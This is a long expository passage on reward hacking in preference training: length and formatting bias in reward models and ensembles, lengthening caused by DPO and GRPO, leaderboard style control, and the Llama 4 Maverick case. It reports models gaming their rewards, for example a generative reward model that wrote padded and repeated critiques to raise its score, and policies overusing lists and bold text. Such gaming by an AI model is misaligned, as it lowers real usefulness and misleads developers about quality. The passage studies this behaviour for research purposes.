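The same problem limits the popular remedy of training several reward models and combining their scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy by pretraining five T5 models at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they saw. The researchers then turned each pretrained model into five reward models for each task, again with different seeds.

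The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed about optimised responses. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, responses selected by a single reward model of the largest size beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average, according to a larger reward model. Combining five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and combining five from different runs raised it to 90%.

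The ensembles could not prevent errors that most of their members made. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with PPO against ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs and found several such errors:

- An assistant trained for helpfulness came to use a list format in about 50% of its responses, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data.
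- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied longer sequences from the original post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Combining scores works when the reward models' errors differ. If one reward model in five gives a list two extra points, the average bonus is only 0.4, but if all five do, it is two. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement then changes nothing, because the models agree. In the assistant experiment, three of the five reward models, when used alone, also produced policies that used lists in about half of their responses, which was enough to determine the ensemble's behaviour.

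Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so counting them in the preference data would not have revealed the reward models' bias towards them. The models may have learned to value a quality associated with lists, such as organisation or completeness, and applied it too widely. Eisenstein and colleagues' general explanation is that a policy can move far from the training data into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

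Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need or made them more varied, for example by adding several scoring heads to one shared model or averaging the weights of several reward models. A shared model seems unlikely to prevent errors common to the whole ensemble, since even separately pretrained reward models had the same errors.

### Lengthening caused by the optimiser

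The training algorithm itself could also make answers longer, whatever the reward. DPO is a natural case to check for this because it has no separate reward model and never samples from the policy during training.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on two human preference datasets. Preferred responses were about 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and about 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. The trained models' answers were on average twice as long as those in the data. On the dialogue data, most of the increase happened in the first tenth of a pass through the training set. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length continued to rise.

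Park and colleagues then examined DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio described earlier. On the original preference data, it had little or no correlation with length. On answers written by the trained policy, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance. They conclude that DPO fails in the same way as a separate reward model, by extrapolating badly beyond its training data.

However, part of that correlation follows from how implicit reward is defined. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and the trained policy tends to choose tokens to which it assigns higher probability than the starting model did. Each token therefore adds a positive amount on average, and longer answers get larger sums even if the policy has learned nothing about length. The doubling in length is better evidence of a problem than this correlation.

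*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues, with a mathematical proof, that the DPO loss is itself sensitive to length. Its modified loss shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance. This result suggests that the original loss contributes to the lengthening but doesn't prove it, because the modified loss could also work by offsetting a preference for longer responses that came from the labels.

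*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. A length penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have worsened it. Length is therefore only one of the features these methods exploit, though smaller models relied on it more.

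A clearer case comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method widely used to train models to reason. GRPO samples several answers to a question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length.

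*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this last step creates a bias. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, both have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a penalty of 1/100 in the short answer and 1/400 in the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, training favours shorter ones, which get more encouragement per token.

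In this setting, a rule that checks the final answer usually determines the reward, so no reward model is involved and the reward doesn't depend on length. Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Wrong answers then stopped growing steadily longer, and reasoning performance did not fall. The researchers argue that this bias caused some of the growth in the length of reasoning models' answers, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper thinking.

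*RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently reached the same diagnosis. In its experiments with a simpler training method, models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models trained on correct answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that training only on correct answers favours short answers, while training only on wrong answers favours long ones.

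Measurements of the effect vary. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at 212. The wrong answers were already much longer than the correct ones before training, perhaps because harder problems take more steps. GRPO therefore can't account for all of the length gap that *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports between wrong and correct answers under that algorithm.

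The bias can also make answers shorter. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), correct and incorrect answers usually balance out within a GRPO step, so the effect is small. In GSPO, a related algorithm that weights whole answers instead of individual tokens, correct answers come to dominate each step, and outputs tend to keep getting shorter.

This matters for the older results because Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all the popular open-source versions of PPO that they examined. Singhal and colleagues also used open-source software, so the optimiser may have affected their lengths. The optimiser can't be the main cause, though, because when they changed only the reward model on Stack, the answers went from longer than the starting model's to shorter. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PPO with both of their rewards, and the summaries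 became longer under one and shorter under the other. Dividing by length also gives a policy no reason to use more bold text.

An increase in response length during training is weak evidence about the reward model unless the researchers also change the reward while keeping the optimiser fixed.

### Rewards that take the form of critiques

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which makes the reward model itself a policy that can exploit the reward it is trained on.

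A generative reward model can pick the better of two responses by luck. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 30% of leading models' correct choices came with flawed critiques. They therefore added a reward for critiques that made the same points as a human critic's, using another language model to compare them.

The first version of the reward measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. If the human made three points, a list of twenty that includes all three has perfect recall. The model learned to write an excessive number of critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks.

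They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own points that match the human's. The list of twenty has a precision of 15% and an F1 score of 0.26, below the 0.5 that their reward required. But after longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for choosing the right response fell. The same thing happened with a separate model they had trained to predict the critique reward. To address this, they instructed the language model that compares critiques to check for repetition first.

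Wang and colleagues describe these cases briefly and give no figures for how long the critiques became. Their earlier test shows how hard such problems are to foresee. On 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, recall was at least as accurate as F1 with each of the three language models they tried as the scorer, and recall's weakness appeared only once a model was trained to maximise it.

Recall gives credit for each expected point in a response and deducts nothing for the rest. A scoring rubric that worked the same way would create the same incentive to write more, even if every item were about content rather than length.

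## Leaderboards and deployed systems

The researchers in the last section chose their own rewards and could inspect them. People outside an AI company can rarely inspect the rewards used to train its products. They can read a finished model's answers and see how others vote on them, mostly through public leaderboards. Developers watch these rankings too, so if voters or AI judges favour longer answers, a developer has a reason to release a wordier model, whether or not its reward model has a length bias.

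### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry regression, which uses the same formula as most reward models but gives each language model a single strength for all its answers.

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists.

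log-odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ₁ × length gap + γ₂ × header gap + γ₃ × bold gap + γ₄ × list gap

Each gap is relative. For length, it is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then normalised the gaps to make the coefficients comparable.

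The regression gives each model its own strength, so the length coefficient depends on how results vary among votes on the same models. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the coefficient rises. The regression then lowers A's strength according to how much longer its answers usually are. The table shows the coefficients.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
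|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning. Between equally strong models, the longer answer would win 56% of the time. This advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text raises the odds by only 2%.

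Adding length to the regression cuts the coefficient for lists by almost three-quarters, while adding formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length. In the French votes described earlier, bold text mattered slightly more than length, but that analysis also adjusted for vocabulary. Such estimates depend heavily on which other variables the regression includes.

The next table shows how some models' overall ranks changed. Models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them, which is why four of these started in sixth place.

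| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked level with much larger ones, fell below most of them. Claude 3 Opus rose six places overall, and from 14th to 7th on a subset of hard prompts.

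Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, although length has by far the largest coefficient. A coefficient measures how much a feature matters across all votes, while a model's change in rank also depends on how its style differs from that of other models.

Style control can remove real differences in answer quality along with the effects of style. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression attributes some of that improvement to length. LMSYS called its analysis observational and hoped to run randomised trials. Style control also applies one set of coefficients to every prompt in a ranking, although a list may suit a how-to guide but not a condolence letter. As the study of the French votes found, adjusting for formatting doesn't necessarily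 bring a ranking closer to independent tests of capability.

The correction also leaves the votes unchanged. A reward model trained on them learns the voters' preference for length unless the developer makes a similar correction during training.

### Tone, and the leaderboard in 2026

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and tone to the four style features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A language model classified each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length again had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, the same as for headers, and −0.043 for a negative tone.

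Emojis made almost no difference once the regression controlled for tone (coefficient −0.004). This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 favours emojis and people don't. However, emojis may help make an answer sound cheerful, so the tone coefficients may include some of their effect.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, before any adjustment for which model wrote them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. The researchers suggest this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult. A fixed penalty for negativity would be wrong on those prompts, just as a fixed penalty for length is wrong when someone wants detail.

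The style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations with votes from April to July 2025.

By 2026, Arena was publishing its rankings for text, vision, search and documents both with and without style control, but its rankings for coding, images and video only without it. In an August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena explained that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so the search ranking would use the regression without style control by default. This implies that style control was already the default for chat.

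In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression after it began counting votes from a new source, ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. In these chats, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Arena corrects for these biases the same way it corrects for style, though neither is related to style.

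Other leaderboards have adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. It reports that users strongly prefer some style features, including length.

Arena's ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals other than votes, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to correct it. These signals also have flaws. Until September 2026, the steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, while one that got everything right the first time received no credit.

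### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, also favored longer answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues addressed this with a regression that predicts GPT-4's choice from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled score is the win rate the regression predicts if the two answers were equally long.

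LMSYS compares the two corrections. In AlpacaEval's, the length term is

tanh((length of A − length of B) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference. Here 20 extra tokens count the same whether the answers are short or long. The tanh function also flattens out: a difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and no difference can give more than 1. A model that writes enormously long answers therefore gets hardly more correction than one whose answers are merely very long. That is sensible if judges stop rewarding extra length at some point, as GPT-4 did with the repeated answers in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

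This correction covers length but not formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred bold text in their edited pairs, and they also describe cases where bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content. The higher AlpacaEval scores of the heavily formatted policies in the previous section may therefore partly reflect the judge's preference for formatting, even after the adjustment for length.

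Zhang and colleagues go further and say that high-ranking models exploit these preferences, citing how heavily those models use the formatting the judge favors. That formatting could have raised their ranks, but a model could also use a lot of bold text and rank highly because its answers are better.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for a leaderboard comes from Meta. On 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* announced Llama 4 Maverick and reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version for anyone to download.

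LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, with the answers and votes. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the published Llama 4 answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the downloadable version as more concise and free of emojis. That version ranked 32nd on LMArena on 12 April.

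Length and formatting probably don't explain the whole 30-place gap between the two versions. When The Decoder looked at the ranking with style control, the experimental version was still fifth. If length and formatting had explained the whole gap, style control should have moved it much closer to the other version's 32nd place.

Several things could explain the rest. Style control did not adjust for tone at the time, and the experimental version fell when Chen, Chiang and colleagues adjusted for tone and emojis as well as formatting. Style control also subtracts an average effect, which may be too small for an unusually showy model. Or the extra tuning may have made the model better to talk to in ways that have little to do with layout. The ranks also exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring models often have very close scores, according to The Decoder.

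It is also not obvious that this was reward hacking. If the true reward is the voters' approval, the experimental version earned it. It was reward hacking only if the votes are a proxy for something else, such as how useful the answers are, and the tuning made the model worse at that. The published comparisons include prompts and answers as well as votes, so outsiders could judge how useful the experimental version's answers were. To find out whether the tuning made the answers less useful, outsiders would also need answers to the same prompts from a version without the tuning.

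The case shows that Meta could produce two versions of a model with very different styles, and that voters much preferred the version with longer and more formatted answers. Meta did not explain in its announcement how it made the experimental version. It could have used a reward model trained on similar votes, or trained the model on example answers in that style.

LMArena changed its rules afterwards. By September 2025, it listed only models that were generally available. It also began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in.

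Critics have argued that large developers can anonymously test many private variants on Arena and publish only the best result. This is best-of-n applied to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model. Arena replied that the benefit is small, around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive.

That addresses the concern about lucky scores but doesn't cover variants that differ in style, because an advantage from longer answers would persist as long as voters preferred them. Judging by the length coefficient from 2024, that advantage could also be larger than 11 points. Arena says that any substantial gain in score must come from a substantial improvement in the model, which is true only if we count whatever voters prefer as an improvement.

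### Where preference learning remains

Much recent training avoids learned rewards by using tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. A policy can't earn these rewards by using bold text, but the optimiser may still change the length of the policy's answers, as GRPO does.

For many requests, a program can't check whether a response is good. It can confirm that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but not that an explanation of this would make sense to a class of twelve-year-olds. Training on such requests requires a judgment of quality from people, a reward model, or a language model acting as a judge.

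Meta says it combined the two kinds of training in Llama 4 Maverick. It first trained the model briefly on example answers, then used reinforcement learning on hard prompts, and finished with a light round of DPO. It kept the first and last stages light because it had found that they could restrict exploration during reinforcement learning and reduce accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. The DPO stage was meant to handle "corner cases related to model response quality" and to balance intelligence with conversational ability.

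DPO learns from preference pairs, so a length bias in the pairs can enter at this last stage even if every earlier reward came from an automatic check. In its announcement, Meta does not say what the rewards in the middle stage were or discuss length and formatting.

Researchers still combine learned reward models with newer algorithms. In September 2026, *BiasReducer* reported training two small language models with GRPO, using RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model.

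The same study offers a rare comparison between reward models and the public. It built a test set from the 140,000 Arena conversations, using pairs in which style conflicts with the voter's choice. Five open reward models picked the answer that the voter had preferred this often:

| Reward model | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 1.7B | 22.9% |
| GRM Llama 8B | 34.1% |
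| GRM Llama 3B | 36.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 50.7% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so four of the five reward models followed style even where the voters had voted against it. Part of this comes from how the researchers chose the pairs, because votes against the usual preference include careless ones that a good reward model would disagree with. But carelessness would have to be very common to explain agreement as low as 20%, and it wouldn't explain why the InternLM2 model agreed with voters so much more often than the rest.

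These are open models that researchers use, and companies may have better ones. The result matters for deployed systems mainly because it shows that a reward model can weight style more heavily than the public does. A policy trained on such a model would overuse stylistic features even if the goal were to please voters.

### Other reasons for a wordy style

Reward hacking is only one possible reason a chatbot answers a simple question with four headings and a summary. Training recipes like Meta's first teach the model to imitate example answers. If those examples are long and full of lists, the model's answers will be too, before any reward is involved.

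Users may also want long, heavily formatted answers. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, treated Arena votes as choices between competing products and estimated how tastes vary across prompts. Tastes differed mainly over style, including verbosity, tone, formatting and readability, though perceived quality was also strongly associated with benchmark scores and reasoning ability. If tastes vary this much, a long answer that annoys one user can be why another comes back, and many people will see any single style as a bias, even if the developer chose it to suit the average user.

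Developers also choose a model's style deliberately. Willison recorded that OpenAI's notes on a March 2025 update to GPT-4o listed "fewer emojis" among the changes. OpenAI had evidently decided that the model used too many. The notes give no reason, so we can't tell whether the emojis had come from a reward model, from the example answers or from an earlier decision to make the model friendlier. Developers can also set a format through a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message.

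Telling these causes apart requires the kind of access that the researchers in the earlier sections had. Developers have it for their own models, but outsiders who see only the finished chatbot do not. One test compares the model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. Another uses the reward model from that training to score the original and padded versions of the same answers. If answers grew longer only during reinforcement learning, and the reward model scored the padded versions higher, the case for reward hacking would be strong. If answers were already long after the first stage of training, the examples used in that stage would be the more likely cause.

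## When the preference loss can tell quality from its correlates

If a reward model overvalues length, collecting more preference data would correct the bias only when it has certain causes. Otherwise, the bias would remain however many comparisons the developer collected. To tell these cases apart, we can ask which reward would minimise the Bradley–Terry loss if the data were unlimited.

### When more data would be enough

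Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a true reward that depends on quality and not on length. For one pair of responses, let p be the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and let m be the margin that the reward model gives A. The expected loss on that pair is

−p × ln σ(m) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−m)

The expected loss on a pair is lowest when σ(m) = p, that is, when the model's margin equals the true difference in reward. A reward model that can represent the true reward therefore minimises the expected loss on every pair by reproducing that reward.

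Length may still predict the labels very well. Take a reward model that adds up two weighted features,

reward = a × quality + b × length

and suppose the raters' own weights are a = 1 and b = 0. If better responses tend to be longer, the longer response will usually win. But among pairs with the same difference in quality, the longer response wins no more often than the shorter one would in its place. Once the model has the right weight for quality, length adds no information, and any value of b other than zero raises the loss. This is true even if the correlation between quality and length is 0.9.

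Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out general conditions for this kind of success. They treat the prompt and its two responses as a treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome, then ask what the rater would have chosen if the responses had been different. Three assumptions make the answer recoverable from the data:

- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the choice that the person would make when given that prompt and those responses.
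- *Unconfoundedness*: the choices people would make are independent of which prompts and responses they happen to get.
- *Positivity*: every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

No dataset literally meets the last condition, because every dataset omits nearly all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about features. *Latent sufficiency* means that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward. *Latent positivity*, a form of overlap, means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. We can then predict the preference between two new responses from the average preference in earlier pairs with the same features.

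These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Separating the model's two weights requires only enough independent variation in quality and length, not every combination of them. But the model must also be able to represent the raters' preferences. If raters want longer answers to some prompts and shorter answers to others, a single weight for length will be wrong for both, even with unlimited data.

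A strong correlation raises the amount of data needed without changing the answer that the data converge to. Let ρ be the correlation between the differences in quality and length across n pairs, with both differences scaled to a standard deviation of one. If margins are small, the standard error of the length weight is about

2 / √(n × (1 − ρ²))

The table shows how many pairs it takes to bring this down to 0.05.

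| Correlation between quality and length | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 2,100 |
| 0.9 | 8,400 |
| 0.99 | 80,400 |

Real reward models need far more data, because they also have to learn to recognise quality in text. But the pattern explains why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar described the errors in their experiment with preset correlations as a statistical problem that more data could solve.

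### When raters reward the feature

None of these assumptions requires raters to want what the developer wants. If raters reward length, an accurate reward model will too, and more labels from them won't change that.

This can happen even if no rater likes long answers. Suppose nine raters in ten judge quality alone, and the tenth is in a hurry and picks whichever response is longer. When two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 55% of the time, and the loss on such pairs is lowest when the longer response's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

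### When quality and length never separate

If length and quality always change together by the same amount, the data determine only the sum of their weights. A weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length fits exactly as well as a weight of 0 on quality and 1 on length.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* gives an example in an appendix, with five items described by three causal features and one spurious feature. The true reward gives the causal features weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.05, and the spurious feature a weight of zero. But the spurious feature appears in exactly the items that have the second causal feature, so the labels determine only the sum of those two features' weights, which is 0.1.

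If both weights start at zero, ordinary gradient training gives them identical updates, so each ends up at 0.05. The appendix reports that the spurious weight does not vanish as the data grow. More data cannot remove it, because no comparison among the five items separates the two features. For the same reason, the spurious weight does no harm until a new item has one feature without the other.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider perfect correlation unrealistic in practice, and length and quality are not perfectly correlated across a whole dataset. The data is more likely to lack examples that distinguish the two among answers far longer than they need to be.

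### When the model measures quality poorly

The analysis so far assumes that the reward model can observe quality directly. A real reward model has to infer quality from text, and it can't always determine whether a proof is valid or a claim is true. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that leaving out any feature that affects the reward leads to omitted-variable bias, in which the missing feature's effect is attributed to other features.

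Suppose, for example, that utility equals quality, which has a variance of one. Length also has a variance of one and a correlation of 0.5 with quality, but no effect of its own on utility. The reward model can't observe quality directly, but it has a measurement equal to quality plus independent noise with a variance of one.

To predict utility from measured quality (with weight a) and length (with weight b), least squares solves

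2a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + b = 0.5

The 2 is the variance of measured quality, and the 0.5 on the left is its covariance with length. The right-hand sides are the covariances of measured quality and length with utility. The solution is a = 0.43 and b = 0.29. Bradley–Terry training on differences between responses gives nearly the same weights when margins are small.

An answer with one extra unit of padding therefore scores 0.29 higher, although its quality and measured quality are unchanged. This happens even though the raters had no preference for length, every combination of quality and length occurs, and the data are unlimited. The bonus arises because length carries some information about the part of quality that the measurement misses.

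The bonus grows as the measurement gets worse:

| Variance of the noise | Weight on measured quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 |

More preference pairs would not move a reward model from one row to another. A model that was better at judging quality would.

The bonus for length helps in some uses, such as choosing among ordinary responses, because longer responses are better on average. With the noise at one, the combined score explains 57% of the variation in quality, compared with 50% for the noisy measurement alone. If we draw 16 ordinary responses and keep the one that scores highest, the combined score raises quality by an average of 1.34 units and the measurement alone by 1.25.

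The advantage disappears if the policy learns to vary length independently of quality. Using the combined score to choose among 16 of its responses then raises quality by only 1.13 units, while using the measurement alone still raises it by 1.25. Weights that are best for ranking ordinary responses can therefore do worse than ignoring length once optimisation has changed what the policy writes.

Emojis can play the same role as length. In an experiment in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), the safer of two responses was always the preferred one, and the researchers usually inserted more emojis into it. The emojis did not influence the labels, but they help a small language model predict them, because it can detect an emoji far more reliably than it can judge safety.

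### When people choose their own prompts

On many preference platforms, the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and like them. Expertise affects both the question and the preference, which violates unconfoundedness.

Suppose that half of all users are experts, whose weight for length is +1, and half are laypeople, whose weight is −0.5. Experts write 90% of the technical prompts and laypeople write 90% of the everyday ones. A reward model trained without information about who is asking will learn a weight of roughly 0.85 for technical prompts and −0.35 for everyday prompts. Technical questions will appear to need longer answers, although in this example the topic doesn't affect what any given person wants.

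Those weights are reasonable guesses as long as the same people keep asking the same kinds of questions. They become wrong if, for example, a hospital offers the assistant to patients, who then ask technical questions and get answers written for doctors. More data from the original users would not help, because it would contain few technical questions from laypeople.

This also affects how we interpret Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that length counted for more in people's ratings when the prompt was longer. Long prompts may need long answers, or people who write long prompts may also like long answers. Only the first explanation justifies a reward that depends on prompt length regardless of who wrote the prompt.

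Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts and responses to a representative group of raters as the gold standard. Random assignment would break the link between who is asking and what they ask. Raters would still differ, so a single reward for all of them would remain an average that may suit some groups badly.

### A theorem that predicts spurious weights

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its main theorem is that preference training "generically" puts nonzero weight on spurious features, even with unlimited data, if those features either differ on average between preferred and rejected responses or correlate with causal features. Length meets at least one of these conditions in almost any real dataset, so the theorem seems to make length bias unavoidable.

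The proof concerns DPO with a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a normalising constant. Minimising the DPO loss is then logistic regression on differences in features. An appendix shows that training a linear reward model is the special case where β is one and the reference weights are zero, so the formulas below use that case.

For each pair, take the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Let μ be the average of these differences. Let Σ be the matrix of their average squares and products, which records how large the differences are and how they vary together. When margins are small, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, and the gradient of the loss at weights θ is approximately

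−μ/2 + Σθ/4

Training stops moving the weights when this is zero, which gives the linearised equilibrium

Σθ = 2μ

With one causal and one spurious feature, scaled so that the average squared difference in each is one, and with ρ as the average product of the two differences, the spurious weight is

θ(spurious) = [2μ(spurious) − 2ρμ(causal)] / (1 − ρ²)

The first term, which the paper calls mean bias, is positive when preferred responses have more of the spurious feature. The second is correlation leakage. According to the paper, this lets weight meant for the causal feature reach the spurious one, even when preferred and rejected responses have equal amounts of the spurious feature on average.

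The paper splits the loss of performance after deployment into two parts. One comes from estimating the weights with a limited sample of size n and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The other comes from the equilibrium weights and doesn't depend on n. If the equilibrium weight for length is positive and longer responses stop being better after deployment, the reward model will make errors that more data from the original source can't prevent.

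That reasoning is sound, but it depends on the equilibrium weight being nonzero.

### Why the two terms can cancel

"Generically" here means that the result holds except on a set of measure zero, roughly a set with no volume among all possible values of μ and Σ. The spurious weight is zero when the two terms cancel exactly. In the proof, this case is one of the exceptions because a small arbitrary change to μ or Σ would break the balance.

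But μ and Σ can't change arbitrarily if raters ignore the spurious feature. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with weight w on the causal feature and zero on the spurious one. Take a pair in which response A exceeds response B by c on the causal feature and by s on the spurious one. When margins are small, A wins with probability about ½ + wc/4 and loses with probability about ½ − wc/4. The pair's average contribution to the preferred-minus-rejected difference is therefore about wc/2 times c for the causal feature and wc/2 times s for the spurious one.

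Averaging over all pairs gives

μ(causal) = w/2

μ(spurious) = ρw/2

With these values, the two terms in the formula for the spurious weight cancel for every ρ. For example, when w is 0.4 and ρ is 0.5, mean bias contributes +0.27 and leakage contributes −0.27. The causal weight is exactly w.

The same holds for any number of features. If the raters' true weights are θ*, the mean difference μ is Σθ*/2, and solving Σθ = 2μ returns θ*. The cancellation therefore follows from the raters' indifference to the spurious feature. Only the approximation requires small margins. The exact loss recovers the true weights at any margin size, as in the favourable case described earlier.

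The theorem's algebra is correct, but the paper also assumes *invariance*, meaning that people's preferences stay the same when spurious features change and causal ones don't. From this it concludes that the true weights on spurious features are zero. With Bradley–Terry labels, that assumption puts the data in the exceptional set that the theorem excludes. Moya and colleagues later repeat the claim about unlimited data, again assuming that preferences depend only on what they call core features.

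Leakage without mean bias can also reflect what raters want. If longer responses tend to be better and better responses tend to win, preferred responses should be longer on average. If they are not longer than rejected ones, raters must be penalizing length, and the formula correctly estimates that preference by giving length a negative weight.

The appendices don't discuss whether Bradley–Terry labels on causal features produce the cancellation. The closest the paper comes is a remark in its discussion that the theory does not require the Bradley–Terry model and depends only on the statistics of feature differences. Raters could follow other choice rules, but many of those lead to the same cancellation. If length differences are on average proportional to quality differences, as they are for jointly normal features, the terms cancel under any rule in which choices depend only on the difference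 in quality.

If raters ignore length, a linear reward model can still give it weight, but only if the log-odds of preference and the length difference are both nonlinear in the quality difference. Suppose the responses in each pair differ in quality by either one point or three, and the better one is always 10% longer. Raters ignore length and notice which response is better but not by how much, and they pick the better one 80% of the time in both cases. A constant weight for quality can't fit these labels, because it predicts a stronger preference at three points than at one. A bonus of ln 4, or 1.39, for being 10% longer fits them perfectly, so the model puts all its weight on length and none on quality.

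Other departures are more likely in practice. Raters may reward length, and the reward model may measure quality poorly, as described above. The paper itself, when introducing spurious features, mentions annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses when content quality is fixed. This preference is a realistic source of length bias, but it contradicts the invariance assumption.

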